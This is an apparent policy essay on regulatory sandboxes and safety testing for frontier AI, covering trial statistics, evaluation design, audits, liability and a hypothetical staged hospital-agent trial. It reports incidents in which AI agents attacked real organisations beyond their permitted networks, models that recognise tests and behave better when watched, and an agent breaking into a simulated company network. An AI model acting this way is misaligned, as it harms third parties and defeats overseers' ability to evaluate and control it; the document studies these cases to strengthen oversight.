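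A popular chatbot could easily reach 3 million uses. But the formula also assumes that every use carries the same risk and that someone notices every harm, and neither is likely to be true of a frontier model.

Deliberate misuse depends on who is using the model. If one user in 100,000 is a determined attacker, a trial with 500 users has about a 0.5% chance of including one, however many requests the other users make. An attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can also publish the method, so the rate of harm may rise suddenly. Utah learned more about this danger from its red team than from Doctronic's clean record.

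Some harm appears only after the trial. A user might learn something dangerous during the trial and act on it the following year, with nothing to connect the act to the model. If only one harm in ten came to light during the trial, supporting the same conclusion would take 30 million uses with no detected harm. Even developers can miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, and its wider search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts.

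The rate of harm also depends heavily on the setup. In Anthropic's first review, which covered 141,006 test runs, six runs attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's incident, agents acted against real targets in about one run in 12, and in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone. These rates are not directly comparable, because all of AISI's runs had internet access, while Anthropic's review included any run that might have had it. But a developer that had seen only the lower rate could have badly underestimated the rate under AISI's conditions.

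### Models that can recognise a test

Statistics from a trial are least useful if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better when it does. Suppose it detects the test in 90% of uses and always behaves safely in those. Only the other 10% show how it would behave elsewhere, so 3 million harmless uses provide only as much evidence as 300,000 would if it never detected the test, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model detects the test every time, even a billion harmless uses put no limit on the harm it might do after release.

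AI agents can already work out a lot about where they are. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

In Anthropic's incidents, some of the models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a test. Researchers later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real network, or they might again find reasons to think it was fake. Anthropic is rightly cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

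A trial that finds no dangerous capabilities in a frontier model is weaker evidence than its size suggests, but even a small trial can provide strong evidence of a danger it does find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a system that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much. If it fails, though, testers can't be sure that it would not have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing power or another attempt.

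### What governments learn without waiving a rule

Governments already study frontier models without granting regulatory relief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Developers voluntarily give it technical access to their models, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, is a good example. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that an AI agent has to break into without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberately planted weakness, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, reviewed its design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five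 months to design, build and secure.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to show that it has the ability, though 12 runs would be far too few to show that a harm was rare. A model with a true success rate of p would succeed 12 times in a row with probability p¹², which is 5% when p ≈ 0.78. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under these conditions.

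The conditions favoured the attacker. A setup error gave the model extra access, so the runs don't show how often it would have succeeded from the starting point AISI intended. No security team was defending the network, and one might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity. However, the error does not explain why the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the newer models still had to find their own way through a hardened network.

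AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November and published the results less than three weeks later. The results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the model's cyber ability, which outsiders would otherwise have had to take on trust. The NCSC used them to urge organisations to reassess their defences. Neither outcome is binding, but people who had no part in the test could act on its findings.

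AISI relies on developers' cooperation for early access to closed models, so a company could refuse to let it test a model likely to do badly. Open-weight models are easier to test. For example, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3 and found it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber ability.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how providers must give the Commission technical access to their models and how it can appoint independent experts to help. Because the Commission can demand access, it doesn't need to offer regulatory relief in return, and it can examine developers who would never volunteer for a sandbox. It still needs people who can run the tests. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI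 safety.

Outside investigators can provide another check. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. The first phase lasts eight weeks. METR may learn more from transcripts of real failures than from a new trial, and examining them exposes nobody to further risk.

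### What supervised real use can add

Laboratory tests also miss things, and Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence of this. The company's pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Contact with the real internet exposed a weakness the testers had not thought to look for. They could then reproduce it in simulation and compare models.

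*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by DSIT and the NCSC in June 2026, makes a similar case for trying frontier models in the government's own cyber defence, arguing that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice. Real networks contain forgotten machines and undocumented changes that a designer might not think to simulate. Staff may also be too busy to check a model's warnings, or may come to trust it too much. A supervised trial could measure how often the model raised false alarms and whether people caught its mistakes. Simulated and real results differed in the AI Airlock, where TORTUS's guardrail against risky requests helped in simulated consultations but made no significant difference in real ones.

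Testing a model in real use works well for studying frequent mistakes that people can catch and correct, but poorly for finding catastrophic ones, because supervisors can observe a catastrophe only by letting it happen. They can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve each action the model recommends, but they then learn less about how it behaves on its own.

Trials of this kind seldom need a waiver. A government department can generally use a model to help defend its own network under existing law, and the TORTUS test ran alongside ordinary care with every legal duty still in force. A waiver is needed when the law requires a person to make a decision, as Utah's did for prescription renewals. A trial under that waiver can show how well the model makes that one decision, but is unlikely to show what it would do with an open internet connection and a different goal.

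## What conditions would make a frontier AI sandbox produce safety knowledge?

Most published proposals for AI sandboxes focus on products such as hiring tools or medical software. Many of their conditions would also suit frontier models, but every condition takes up regulators' time or makes firms less willing to take part.

### Fixing the question and the stopping point

The FCA makes firms set their measures in advance so that they can't declare success whatever the result. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note that draws on a Brussels workshop, recommends that each applicant name the specific issue its project would test and that authorities fix the method and expected outputs before the test begins. A trial can determine whether staff catch at least 95% of a frontier model's dangerous mistakes, but "Is it safe?" is too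 broad a question to answer.

One contributor to the note objected that a sandbox isn't a scientific experiment, since it usually has no hypothesis and no method that guarantees reproducible results. They cared more about having skilled, independent officials with enough time to investigate. A fixed question can also distract testers from surprises, such as the weakness that Anthropic found only because its models reached the real internet. The note therefore recommends listing the expected kinds of evidence in advance but leaving room for unexpected problems.

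Rules for when to stop a test would help with Allen's worry that a "cheerleader" regulator may let a bad test continue. Responsible AI UK's *Response to the DSIT's Call for Evidence on the AI Growth Lab* (2026), from a network of researchers, calls for the power to end a pilot immediately. It cites OECD guidance that a test's terms can set thresholds for stopping, based on indicators such as consumer complaints.

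Someone also needs the authority to halt a test and the will to use it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would not let the evaluator block a model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse it. The appliedAI Institute, a German research body, recommends separating the officials who police products from those who promote innovation. Strict thresholds will sometimes halt a harmless test and delay the developer. Developers could accept that more easily if a halt began as a pause, with a deadline for deciding whether to resume.

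### Checking and publishing the results

In Utah and in Britain's AI Airlock, companies assessed much of their own work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside auditors with access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. Auditors would disclose financial ties to developers and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor.

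Developers can object that this exposes their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. A few auditors could read the most secret material on the developer's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a determined developer might still hide a bad result. Auditors are also scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government must do the auditing at first, because there is no independent private market for it yet.

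Outsiders can learn from a sandbox evaluation only if its findings are published. In its *Response to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consultation* (2025), the British consumer group Which? calls for exit reports that anyone can read free of charge. CybeRights Center says regulators should suspect under-reporting if a sandbox reports no failures.

*Learning from Practice* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, explains that firms hesitate to join sandboxes because they fear losing a lead over competitors, inviting enforcement, exposing commercial secrets and attracting bad publicity. CIPL recommends strong confidentiality but also praises Norway's data protection authority, which publishes a detailed exit report on every sandbox project.

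CybeRights Center suggests a confidential technical file for regulators and a substantive public version. Frontier models would need one more exception, since a full account of how an agent broke into a network could help attackers. The public version could report the break-in promptly but leave out the method until the network's owner had fixed the flaw.

### Protecting people outside the test

A developer that won't have to pay for damage has less reason to prevent it. Responsible AI UK and Which? want participants to remain liable for harm to others. BILETA, an association for technology law, proposes strict corporate liability modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. CIPL wants regulators to be more lenient with participants who act in good faith. These positions are compatible if regulators forgo fines but victims can still claim compensation, as under the EU's AI Act.

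A frontier model could cause more damage than its developer can pay for, so the developer would also need insurance. One contributor to CybeRights Center's note wants bystanders to be able to hold the state liable too, which would give the government a financial reason to supervise carefully.

A sandbox should also limit which rules it can waive. Responsible AI UK would let a pilot suspend a rule that reserves a job for a person, but it would not relax safety standards where harm could be irreversible. For frontier developers, that principle would keep in force the duties to test for dangerous abilities, secure the model and report incidents. In March 2026, Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's AI Growth Lab would treat safety obligations as red lines. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the Lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

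Strict requirements can put off small firms, as the OECD reports from Korea. CybeRights Center would keep the requirements and help those firms meet them. It argues that cost or difficulty alone does not justify relaxing a rule, since clearer guidance may solve the problem.

Containment matters more for frontier agents than for most of the products these proposals cover. CybeRights Center recommends that developers test the limits on what an agent can do, decide when it must hand over to a person, and build in workable ways to intervene. Given the incidents in summer 2026, a regulator should add an independent check of the network before each test and a new review of permissions whenever a more capable model arrives. Both would take up the time of scarce specialists, and tighter isolation makes a test less realistic.

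### Ending the trial and using the findings

A firm end date keeps a trial from becoming a permanent exemption, as happened with Canada's crypto platforms. CybeRights Center also favours short, predictable timelines because an open-ended process is hardest on small firms. Which? would allow extensions to strengthen early findings, and DSIT worries about a "cliff-edge" when a pilot ends and the old rule returns. An extension is reasonable if the regulator names the data it still needs and admits no new customers while collecting it.

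Governments can also ignore what a sandbox finds. Nabil wants mandatory reviews that feed findings into agencies' rules, and thinks annual reports to Congress are too infrequent. A stronger version would require the government to state, within a few months of each exit report, which rules it will tighten, loosen or keep, and why. This would take officials' time and might embarrass ministers, but it need not force them to change the law after one trial. The consumer group Which? opposes a fast track to permanent changes, and Responsible AI UK would prefer evidence from a series of experiments.

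Sandbox findings can support new protections as well as looser rules. The Institute for the Future of Work suggests using sandboxes to try out possible future laws in areas that have none. This would suit frontier AI, where there is often no safety rule to waive.

Together, these conditions could leave a voluntary sandbox with no participants. According to Nabil, several US fintech sandboxes with less demanding terms had admitted nobody by late 2021. The OECD reports that Israel offers grants to firms and funds the regulators that run its AI sandboxes. For frontier models, a government could instead make the most important safety tests compulsory and keep the sandbox for questions that need real users.

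### A hypothetical trial in three stages

Suppose a developer wants to sell hospitals an AI agent that repairs security flaws in their computer networks, and a rule requires an engineer to approve every change. A sandbox trial would test which changes, if any, the agent could safely make without approval. As in Utah's pilots, the agent would gain autonomy in steps, but here the regulator would set the thresholds beforehand.

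| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Three months | Three months |
| Users | Independent evaluators only | 3 hospitals | 10 hospitals |
| Permissions | Acts freely in an isolated copy of a network | Proposes changes for an engineer to approve | Makes reversible changes to office systems alone |
| Data due | Full logs, including attempts to leave the network | Proposals rejected, and planted dangerous proposals missed | Every change, reversal, outage and near miss |
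| Trigger for a halt | Any connection to the outside | Any unapproved change, or a fifth planted proposal missed | Any action outside permitted systems, or any harm to a patient |
| Rule the result would inform | How to isolate tests of capable agents | Whether one engineer's approval is enough | Which changes need approval |

In stage 1, an attempt to leave the network would delay the next stage until the evaluators understood it, even if the barriers held. In stage 2, the evaluators would hide 200 dangerous proposals among the real ones and block any that an engineer approved. If engineers missed 5% of such proposals, they would have less than a 3% chance of missing four or fewer, so passing would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. Failing would suggest that the existing rule is less safe than it seems and that hospitals need a second reviewer.

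Only stage 3 would need a waiver. If the agent made 3,000 changes without serious harm, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at one in 1,000 changes. That might be acceptable for office systems, where staff can undo a mistake, but not for equipment that keeps patients alive. After stage 3, the agent would go back to proposing changes while the government decided on the waived rule, so hospitals could keep using it without a permanent exemption.

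The developer would probably have a better model before the seven-month trial ended. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. By that standard, a new model would have to repeat stage 1, and perhaps the later stages if it behaved differently. The developer could avoid the delay by keeping the old version in the trial, but the results would describe a model it might soon retire. The trial also wouldn't measure deliberate misuse or very rare disasters, which evaluators would have to study separately in isolation.

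### Legal protection for outside researchers

Governments can also ease the rules for people who look for faults in models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies often block such work through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates called in March 2024 for a "safe harbor", a promise to protect good-faith testing.

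The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers, CyberScoop reports. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, to relax some terms of service and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims.

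The HackerOne promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a researcher's test agent escaped into another firm's network, that firm would not have authorised the intrusion. Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues would limit protection to people who follow established good practice, and would not let that protection create a gap in liability. BILETA wants protection for researchers who red-team high-risk models. A law giving this protection could bring in testers whom the developer did not choose, without waiving any of the developer's safety duties.

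### Sandboxes that several countries share

Few governments have enough specialists to supervise a frontier model alone. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends that EU countries run joint sandboxes, which the AI Act allows. Countries could pool their staff, and firms would have fewer lenient regulators to choose from. The sandbox could divide places by national quota or in proportion to applications. Participants far from a shared laboratory could get extra remote computing power instead.

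CIPL wants EU countries to recognise one another's results so that developers don't have to repeat tests. It suggests that countries specialise, for example in general-purpose AI, but acknowledges that some might favour their own industries. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) points out that harmonisation covers legal procedure but not the daily experience of working with a sandbox, so firms may still face different expectations in each country.

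GFIN's cross-border fintech trials struggled because each firm had to satisfy every regulator's entry criteria. Countries could avoid this problem for frontier AI by accepting the same measurements but making their own decisions. If a joint team found that an agent left its permitted network in two of 500 runs, one country might allow a limited trial and another might refuse. Each country would need a say in the method, access to the raw data and the right to repeat part of the test. Developers would gain less than from automatic approval everywhere, but the most lenient country couldn't decide for the others.

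### Conditions for a zone and conditions for a single test

A zone can impose the same basic conditions on every developer inside it. These could include keeping all safety duties in force, carrying insurance, reporting incidents, admitting outside evaluators and meeting security standards like those proposed for compute zones. DSIT's Growth Lab plan similarly separates red lines from individual licences. CybeRights Center recommends national minimum conditions on admission, supervision, reporting and exit for local sandboxes.

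A test's question, stopping thresholds and containment plan need case-by-case supervision because they depend on what the particular model can do. A zone could require an independent check of every test network, but someone would still have to inspect each one. It could also set an end date for each developer's regulatory relief, though a company that had built a data centre there would press hard for renewal.

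A government could therefore limit the zone's lasting relief to matters such as permits and power and require a separate sandbox agreement for any test that needs a waiver. Britain may try something similar, since DSIT plans to explore place-based sandboxes to complement its AI Growth Zones.
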